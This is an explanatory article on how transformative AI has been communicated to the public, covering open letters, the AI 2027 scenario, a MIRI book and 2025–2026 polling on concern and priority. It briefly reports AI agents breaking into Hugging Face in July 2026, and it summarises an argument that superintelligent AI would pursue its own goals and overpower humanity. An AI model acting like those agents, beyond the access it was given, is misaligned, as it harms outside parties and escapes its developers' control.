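# Public communication about transformative AI: attention, silence, alarm and reassurance

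## What transformative AI is and how the public has been told about it

Public communication about transformative AI is what scientists, companies, campaigners, journalists and officials tell the public about artificial intelligence that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. For years, mainly a small group of specialists discussed the subject. It reached a mass audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and since then researchers and campaigners have tried to get people talking about it with an open letter, a one-sentence statement, a fictional scenario and a book. Up to 2025, many people told pollsters that AI worried them, but few ranked it among the most important problems. This is less true in late 2026, after a series of AI incidents and with AI an issue in the US midterm elections.

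### Transformative AI and its neighbours

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of three ways, none of which requires it to be conscious. AI might be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It might perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages. Or a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance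 or autonomous weapons, might become the main cause of such a transition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. The idea overlaps with transformative AI, but a system could be transformative without being general. For example, a system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up research enough to remake the economy while failing at much else that people do. Superintelligence, in the definition Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

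An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the people who warn about transformative AI think it carries such a risk, but this is not part of the definition of transformative AI, so a person can consistently expect transformative AI without expecting a catastrophe. Preparedness means the plans, rules, skills and reserves that people put in place before an event and that reduce the harm it does.

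Transformative AI is hard to define precisely, even for specialists. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

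Most surveys ask about "AI" without specifying what they mean by it. A respondent who says that AI worries her may be thinking of software that screens job applications, a scam call in a cloned voice, her son's homework or human extinction, and the published percentage doesn't show which. A figure on AI in general is therefore weak evidence of what people think about transformative AI, unless the question describes that more drastic possibility.

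### Hearing, worrying and ranking

Suppose a town still has lead water pipes under some of its streets. A resident has awareness of the issue if she has heard or read about it, for example in the local paper. If she tells a pollster that the pipes worry her, that is concern. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue against others, and hers may be low. When the council asks what it should fix first, she may list the pipes seventh, after problems such as rents, the buses and the school roof. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that a particular reading of it seems natural. The paper can present the same inspection report as a story about children's health or about water bills, and its readers will come away with different ideas of what the problem is.

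Salience, or how highly the public ranks an issue, matters most politically. When an issue ranks low, elites and institutions mostly determine policy, according to research cited by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They have a stake in the matter because they work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, but the claim is common in political science.

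### The debate before ChatGPT

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He admitted that he could not expect to convince many readers, because the estimate rested on many undocumented conversations. The technical advisers he talked to most were three fairly junior researchers who were also his friends. One of them, Dario Amodei, later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky also quoted an opposing view from Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

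Within a few years people in this circle were asking why nobody outside it seemed interested. They asked directly in two threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the first, *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, from December 2021, Gooen (2021) observed that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would cause an uproar, whereas companies that said they were trying to build AGI met with silence. He assumed that governments took the claim as marketing. Some readers replied that the companies were overconfident, others that governments were incompetent or that AGI would arrive too gradually to give any one firm a dominant position. Another commenter pointed out that governments also showed little concern about plans to colonise Mars, replace national currencies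 and sell fusion power. Even after Covid-19, governments had not made much of the obvious preparation for pandemics.

In August 2022, Addy wrote in *Why does no one care about AI?* (Addy, 2022) that people saw the sense in worrying about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, but would think anyone who worried about AI had watched too many science-fiction films. Several of the post's 47 comments blamed the association with fiction. One noted that other catastrophes have smaller versions that everyone remembers, such as Ebola or Hiroshima, while uncontrollable AI has none. Others said that people left the matter to experts and saw nothing they could do themselves that was comparable to cutting carbon emissions.

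One commenter doubted the premise and asked how many strangers Addy had tried. He pointed to surveys, including one in which 67 per cent of respondents expressed concern about AI becoming uncontrollable. Another commenter mentioned a Swiss survey in which nearly half of 1,245 members of the public feared at least a little that a superintelligence and robots would take power, compared with a quarter of 327 "opinion leaders" from business, administration, science and education. Addy replied that people perhaps say they worry when asked but don't think about it much, which is a fair description of what the thread had turned up.

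Not everyone in the thread wanted the silence to end. One participant expected public awareness to intensify the race towards powerful AI, and another advised against promoting the issue beyond researchers until somebody could explain how making it political would help. The movement was also divided about the risk. A month earlier, for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) had interviewed 22 members who doubted the risk or thought it overrated, and came to believe that the arguments needed to be communicated better.

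### 2023: a letter and a sentence

ChatGPT let people try AI for themselves, and within months AI moved to the front of media attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not agree on this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

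The letter raised immediate harms, the ones AI causes now or soon will in everyday life, alongside the largest ones. Its questions ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and the loss of control over civilisation. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed by the time Goudarzi (2023) wrote about it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the total later passed 31,000. Executives of the major AI companies were not among the signatories, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, was soon reportedly backing his own ChatGPT competitor.

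The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign the next statement, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed. No leader of Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

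The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* addressed nobody in particular and asked for no law, pause or treaty, which presumably made it easier for company heads to sign. The organisers wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. They also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people know that others take the risk seriously and know that those others know it too. This implies that people who worry keep quiet because they think they are alone. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a simpler reason. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* quotes him as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

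The campaign immediately drew suspicion. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, wondered whether it was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then helped write them. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the newspaper, had already argued in March that talk of apocalypse helped OpenAI's marketing. People who accept this argument can take a warning about extinction as an advertisement for the product.

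### 2025: a scenario and a book

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents transformative AI through a story. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the material to make it engaging. The scenario, published online on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Readers can choose between two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The scenario also forecasts public opinion. In late 2026, the mainstream gives up hope that the hype will blow over, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

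*AI 2027* was written for a general audience and invited argument rather than action. It described itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", named predictive accuracy as its goal and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. The date in the title still caused trouble. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one, while their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A reader who knew only the title could easily have missed that. In a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed the scenario's mixed first reception, in which some reviewers praised its creativity and others questioned its method.

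*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published on 16 September 2025, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had spent two decades on technical research into advanced AI. In April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly expressed despair in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". By 2024 the institute had put policy and communications ahead of technical work, and MIRI (2024) stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI will develop goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that humanity would lose the conflict. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone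 on Earth will die, and they insist that they mean this literally.

In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI listed getting everyone to talk about the situation among the book's primary goals, and it wanted to rally both "key decision-makers and regular people". MIRI wants an international treaty that bans superintelligence, and it asks ordinary supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington, on condition that 100,000 others pledge too. Critics have disputed the argument as much as the tone. One response is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). A separate appeal from the Future of Life Institute, also from autumn 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It has gathered about 134,000 signatures,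 more than four times as many as the pause letter.

### Two disputes

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI in general below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60 per cent said that losing control of AI concerned them. One explanation for why people say little about this concern is that they are really worried but hold it back, because the subject frightens them, they see nothing to do about it, or they expect others to laugh. The other is that they are hardly worried, and say they are concerned only because a pollster has asked. The Center for AI Safety tried to signal that others share the fear. Such a signal could lead people to voice a worry they have been suppressing, but it can do little if they are hardly worried in the first place.

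The other dispute is over whether alarming or reassuring messages leave societies better prepared. Alarming communication aims to raise the audience's sense of danger or urgency, and reassuring communication aims to lower it. Even those who want more alarm disagree about how alarming to be. Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that moderates and MIRI each think their own message is better public relations. The moderates want to keep the trust of universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a blunt case. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather talk about jobs and children than about extinction. Those who favour reassurance fear that alarm will lead to fatalism or hasty rules. AI companies are hard to place, since they promote their products but some of their leaders called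 in 2026 for a slower pace.

The parties disagree on how to tell whether a message has worked. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty, as The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. Trippenbach and colleagues look for citizens who demand regulation. Hendrycks, in the Center for AI Safety's press release, spoke of setting up institutions early so that AI would not catch the world off guard as Covid-19 had. His standard is the closest of the three to preparedness, and counting readers, signatures or marchers does not show whether it has been met.

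## Awareness, concern and priority: what the surveys measure

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who worry about AI ranges from 40 to 80 per cent, and the share who treat it as a political priority ranges from under 1 per cent to more than half. Much of this spread comes from differences in what pollsters ask. They can ask whether people have heard of AI, whether it worries them, whether they think it could end humanity, how they rank it against other issues, and whether they talk about it. A person can answer yes to the first three and still rank AI low and rarely talk about it. Nearly all of this polling is American, and most of it concerns AI in general.

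### Hearing about AI and worrying about it

Almost all US adults have heard of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about 1,300 US adults in each of two surveys, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" In the second survey, which ran from mid-June to mid-July 2026, 76 per cent answered at least "a moderate amount", including 43 per cent who answered "a great deal" or "a lot". Only 5 per cent answered "nothing at all".

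Voters hear more about AI than about some subjects that matter more to them. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about several topics. Forty-eight per cent said "a lot" for AI, compared with 36 per cent for health care costs and access. Yet Americans are much more likely to choose health care than AI as a priority for their government, so how much people hear about an issue is a poor guide to how much they want done about it.

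Questions about worry give more varied results. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, 80 per cent answered very or somewhat when asked "How concerned are you about AI", and 35 per cent gave those answers when asked how excited they were. The two figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of respondents were both concerned and excited.

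In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults to weigh their concern about the increased use of AI in daily life against their excitement. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The first and last groups together make up 89 per cent, which is much closer to Quinnipiac's 80 per cent than the usual headline figure of 52 per cent is, although someone who feels neither emotion may also answer "equally".

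Neither question is about transformative AI. Quinnipiac's interviewers described AI as technology that enables computers to do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions, and Pew's wording refers to daily life. Respondents given either description were probably thinking of chatbots rather than the end of most paid work.

### Believing that AI could end humanity

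Extinction is the one drastic possibility that pollsters often ask the public about, though it is only part of transformative AI. Results depend on how strong a claim people are asked to accept. In May 2023, 61 per cent of more than 4,440 US adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. Even people who see only a small chance of this can agree that it "could" happen. The news outlet Politico and the research firm Public First instead offered a scale of risk to 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, as The Blaze reported in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Depending on which answers they count, journalists could truthfully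 report that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans fear extinction. The political news site Talking Points Memo used the 63 per cent figure in *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked respondents to rate several risks from the growth of AI. Thirty-three per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Larger shares saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and increasing inequality (54 per cent).

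Answers can also depend on the period a question covers. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults in April 2023 about extinction within 10 years and within 50. A person can consistently think the danger is negligible over 10 years and serious over 50.

### Ranking AI against other issues

Salience is harder to measure, because the results depend heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. If a pollster asks the resident with lead pipes under her street what the town's biggest problems are, she has to think of the pipes herself, and the rents or the buses may come to mind first. If the pollster reads out twenty problems, she only has to recognise the pipes as one that bothers her. With open questions, the pollster also has to sort the answers into categories. A man who fears that software will take his job may answer "jobs", and the pollster will count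 him under the economy.

The polling firm Gallup has long asked Americans to say in their own words what the most important problem facing the country is. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that many answers in August 2026 concerned the economy or the government itself. In December 2025, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked people to name up to five government priorities, also in their own words. According to its *2026* (2025), about 7 in 10 named at least one economic issue, 44 per cent named immigration and 41 per cent named health care.

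When respondents pick issues from a list, the share who name any one issue depends partly on how many they can pick. A respondent picking at random from twenty issues would name a given issue 5 per cent of the time with one choice, 10 per cent with two and 25 per cent with five. If 6 per cent put AI in their top two in one poll and 21 per cent put it in their top five in another, those figures alone don't show that its importance has more than tripled.

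Other pollsters let people rate any number of issues as important. In NBC News's exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In total, 56 per cent considered data centres at least a major factor. But in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1 per cent of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in deciding that vote, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation. Both results can be true because a voter can call prices, corruption and data centres all major factors but name only one issue as the most important.

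Endorsing a hypothetical candidate is easier still, because voters don't have to weigh the candidate's position on AI against their party or views on taxes. In a Quinnipiac poll from late September, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

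### A quarter of voters

Voters can believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a survey of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. Twenty-five per cent of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue.

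Subtracting the 25 per cent from the 27 leaves 2 per cent who did both. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Share of registered voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two issues | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The 2 per cent is approximate. If 27 and 25 are both rounded, the overlap could be anything from 1 to 3 per cent, or roughly 30 to 90 people in a sample of this size.

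The overlap is also about what one would expect if the two answers were unrelated, since 6 per cent of 27 per cent is 1.6 per cent. In June 2026, about 7 per cent of American voters who thought extinction from AI likely put AI in their top two issues, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of other voters, and rounding could account for the difference. Two-thirds of the few who put AI in their top two had not called extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons.

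The title's "don't care" goes too far, however. A voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and a sick parent's medical bills, cares about it. Someone who thinks no politician can do anything about it may care too. Jain's own explanation was that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compared it with abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who took part in the same discussion, worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient.

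None of these figures measures how often people talk about AI. A direct question would be, for example, "In the past month, how often have you talked about AI with family, friends or colleagues?" We can't infer the answer from the other measures, because a person can hear about AI on television every day and never mention it to anybody. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came closer when they surveyed US adults on their willingness to engage with science related to AI, but people who are willing to engage with a subject don't necessarily talk about it.

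### The trend before the summer of 2026

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising, and in 2026 it reached a majority for the first time, at 55 per cent.

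On other measures, opinion worsened later. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. In a survey series by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Public opinion of AI in general had therefore begun to worsen before the incidents of that summer.

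The five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues showed in June 2025 that AI had low salience. In April 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th among 39 issues for US voters, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff from the same month, 6 per cent expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living.

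Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence on the first half of 2026, because 1,241 people answered both. Between February–March and June–July, the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 per cent, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42 to 40 per cent. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance. But opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. It rose by 12.5 percentage points among those who answered both surveys, so the increase cannot be explained merely by the second survey reaching a more hostile group of people.

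Chapman University's 2026 survey of what Americans fear can't show whether fear of AI has risen since the year before, because it was the first of these annual surveys to ask about AI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy strach Amerykanów. AI znalazła się tuż obok widma wojny światowej*. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that two fears about AI were in the top ten "for the first time", with AI harming the political process in third place and AI hurting the economy in seventh. About half of Americans had these fears in the spring of 2026. The Polish newspaper added that the margin of error, nearly 4 points either way, makes it hard to establish the order of the fears from third to tenth place.

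### The incidents and the election

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably been responsible. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, but President Trump rejected the idea and called the warnings a "hoax". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the calls for a slowdown.

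AI became a higher priority for Americans during the same months. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No other issue grew as much that year. By October, AI had caught up with crime and taxes but was still far behind the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent).

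| Date | How the pollster measured priority | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| December 2025 | AI in top five issues for president and Congress | 7% | Navigator Research |
| April 2026 | AI's rank among 39 issues | 29th | Gizmodo |
| May–June 2026 | AI in top two issues | 6% | Jain |
| August 2026 | AI in top five issues | 11% | Navigator Research |
| September 2026 | AI in top five issues | 16% | Navigator Research |
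| October 2026 | AI in top five issues | 21% | Navigator Research |
| October 2026 | AI and data centres as most important issue in vote for Congress | under 1% | Cato Institute |
| November 2026 | Data centres as crucial or major factor in vote for Congress | 56% | Nazzaro and Frazin |

In the table, only Navigator's figures come from the same question asked before and after the summer, so any argument about how the incidents affected salience has to rest mainly on them.

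Annenberg's second survey closed on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so the jump in opposition to data centres must have had other causes. The rise that Blue Rose had measured by April must also have had other causes. The cause of Navigator's increase from 7 to 11 per cent is unclear, because the increase happened at some point between December and August, and AI was already gaining importance in the spring.

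The 10-point change between August and October is harder to explain without the news of those weeks, but that news included the aftermath of the attack, the warnings from Anthropic, the dispute between Sanders and Trump, and an election campaign in which candidates in Ohio, Texas and elsewhere attacked data centres. Three monthly figures cannot separate these influences. Daily polling might have shown a jump on a particular date. A pollster could also have interviewed the same people before and after the attack and compared those who had heard of it with similar people who had not. However, people who follow such news may differ in other ways too.

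AI became more popular in the same month that it became a higher priority, which fits badly with the idea that the public simply became frightened. In September, 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. By early October the figures were 46 and 45 per cent, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Some of this change may be chance variation between samples. People who like AI and use it every week may also have come to see it as something the government should deal with.

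This kind of attention can also fade. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem, compared with less than 1 per cent in August 2026.

It is unknown whether the incidents made more people believe in extinction, because the polls before and after them asked different questions. In June, The Argument found that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction was likely, and in October, ABC News and its partners found that 33 per cent of adults saw a high risk. The polls also sampled different populations, so the 6-point difference cannot be treated as a rise. The 61 per cent of May 2023 and Politico's 63 per cent of September 2026 come from different questions too, but they show that many Americans could imagine AI destroying humanity long before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

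### Data centres, jobs or transformative AI

The best-documented change in opinion concerns data centres. In September 2025 the public was evenly split on them, with 44 per cent in support, according to a poll by the news site Heatmap cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, with 48 per cent of all Americans strongly opposed. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) gives Navigator's figures, which are lower but rose steeply, from 32 per cent opposed in December 2025 to 58 per cent in September 2026. In the NBC exit poll, opposition reached 76 per cent.

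People who oppose a local data centre usually choose money and water as their reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Those were the only three reasons listed, so respondents could not say that they opposed a data centre because they thought the AI inside might one day escape human control.

Opinions on AI and on data centres are still related. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fear of being replaced by AI, as well as for rising energy prices. Talking Points Memo, however, described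 anger at data centres and fear of extinction as separate channels of opposition. Annenberg's results support the second view for the first half of 2026, since opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while expectations of AI itself hardly changed. If growing fear of AI had been the main cause, those expectations should have worsened too.

The exit poll is therefore weak evidence of attention to transformative AI. Nazzaro and Frazin describe its question as being about data centres, while the Cato Institute refers to AI and data centres together. Either way, a voter angry about her electricity bill could have answered "crucial" without thinking about where AI might lead.

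Fear about jobs has grown as well. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. A smaller share worry about their own jobs, but that share has also grown. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Quinnipiac recorded a similar rise for AI specifically, from 21 to 30 per cent.

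Job loss can be an immediate harm, such as a few redundancies in a call centre, or it can be on the scale of transformative AI, since AI that took over most of the world's paid work would meet Karnofsky's definition. Most of the survey questions do not distinguish between the two. Blue Rose came closest by asking about "entire industries being eliminated by AI" before alternatives become available, a prospect that worried more than three in four respondents.

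Otherwise, people's concerns are mostly about everyday subjects. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported for Fox News that in April 2026, 63 per cent of voters said AI mostly hurt privacy and 56 per cent said it hurt US job creation. Across Annenberg's two surveys, respondents had the worst expectations for personal privacy, children's safety online and employment. The list of 13 areas did not include loss of control or extinction, which again limits what one can conclude.

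Respondents strongly support human control of AI when pollsters mention it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, said his greatest concern was the loss of jobs and imagined self-driving lorries on the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*. His answer combined a near danger with a distant one, so a pollster who wanted to put him in one category would have to choose it for him. Navigator's list has a similar problem, because its most common worry, which 44 per cent put in their top two, combines cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity.

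Data centres and jobs therefore probably contributed a good deal to the increase in salience during 2026. Fear of transformative AI may also have contributed, especially after July, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question about that fear before and after the summer.

### Other countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Common fears included job displacement, misuse and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". So some people in many countries were already thinking about transformative AI, or at least its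 worst outcomes, before the attack on Hugging Face.

A third is far more than the 6 per cent of American voters who put AI in their top two that same month. The gap doesn't show that people in other countries care more, because Public First asked about the next five years, and many people expect AI to matter more later than it does now. An American who wants Congress to deal with grocery prices today can still name AI as a concern for 2031.

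People in the United States and Canada had the most negative views on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil, where many people hope for economic growth and wider opportunities. Because the American trend figures come from one of the two most pessimistic countries surveyed, they don't represent opinion in countries such as Nigeria or Vietnam.

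## Why people who are worried do not talk about it

Most American voters who think that AI will probably drive humanity extinct do not count it among their top issues. Some of them may not fully believe their own answer. Others may push the thought away, expect ridicule, have more pressing troubles or see nothing they could do. The reason matters because someone who doubts the danger would need evidence before speaking up, while someone who fears ridicule would need to know that others are worried too. Most of the research behind these explanations is about other subjects, such as climate change, public health and behaviour in emergencies, and only a little of it is about AI.

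### Doubt that it will happen

Many people may think that transformative AI is far off or unlikely. This can be a reasonable position, because many experts hold a similar view. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10, so the top two levels come closest to transformative AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave those two levels a combined probability of 35 per cent, so they took transformative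 AI by 2040 seriously but thought a smaller change more likely. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the public expected less change than experts, with an average level of 7.25 compared with 8.06.

The institute also asked about AGI, defined strictly as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. A 40-year-old who accepted these figures would conclude that AGI will probably not have arrived by the time she is 64.

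The panel forecast whether most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI itself. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its first report after a critic found an error involving this kind of question.

Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, experts estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecast was 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The median forecast for a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was 62 per cent among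 experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

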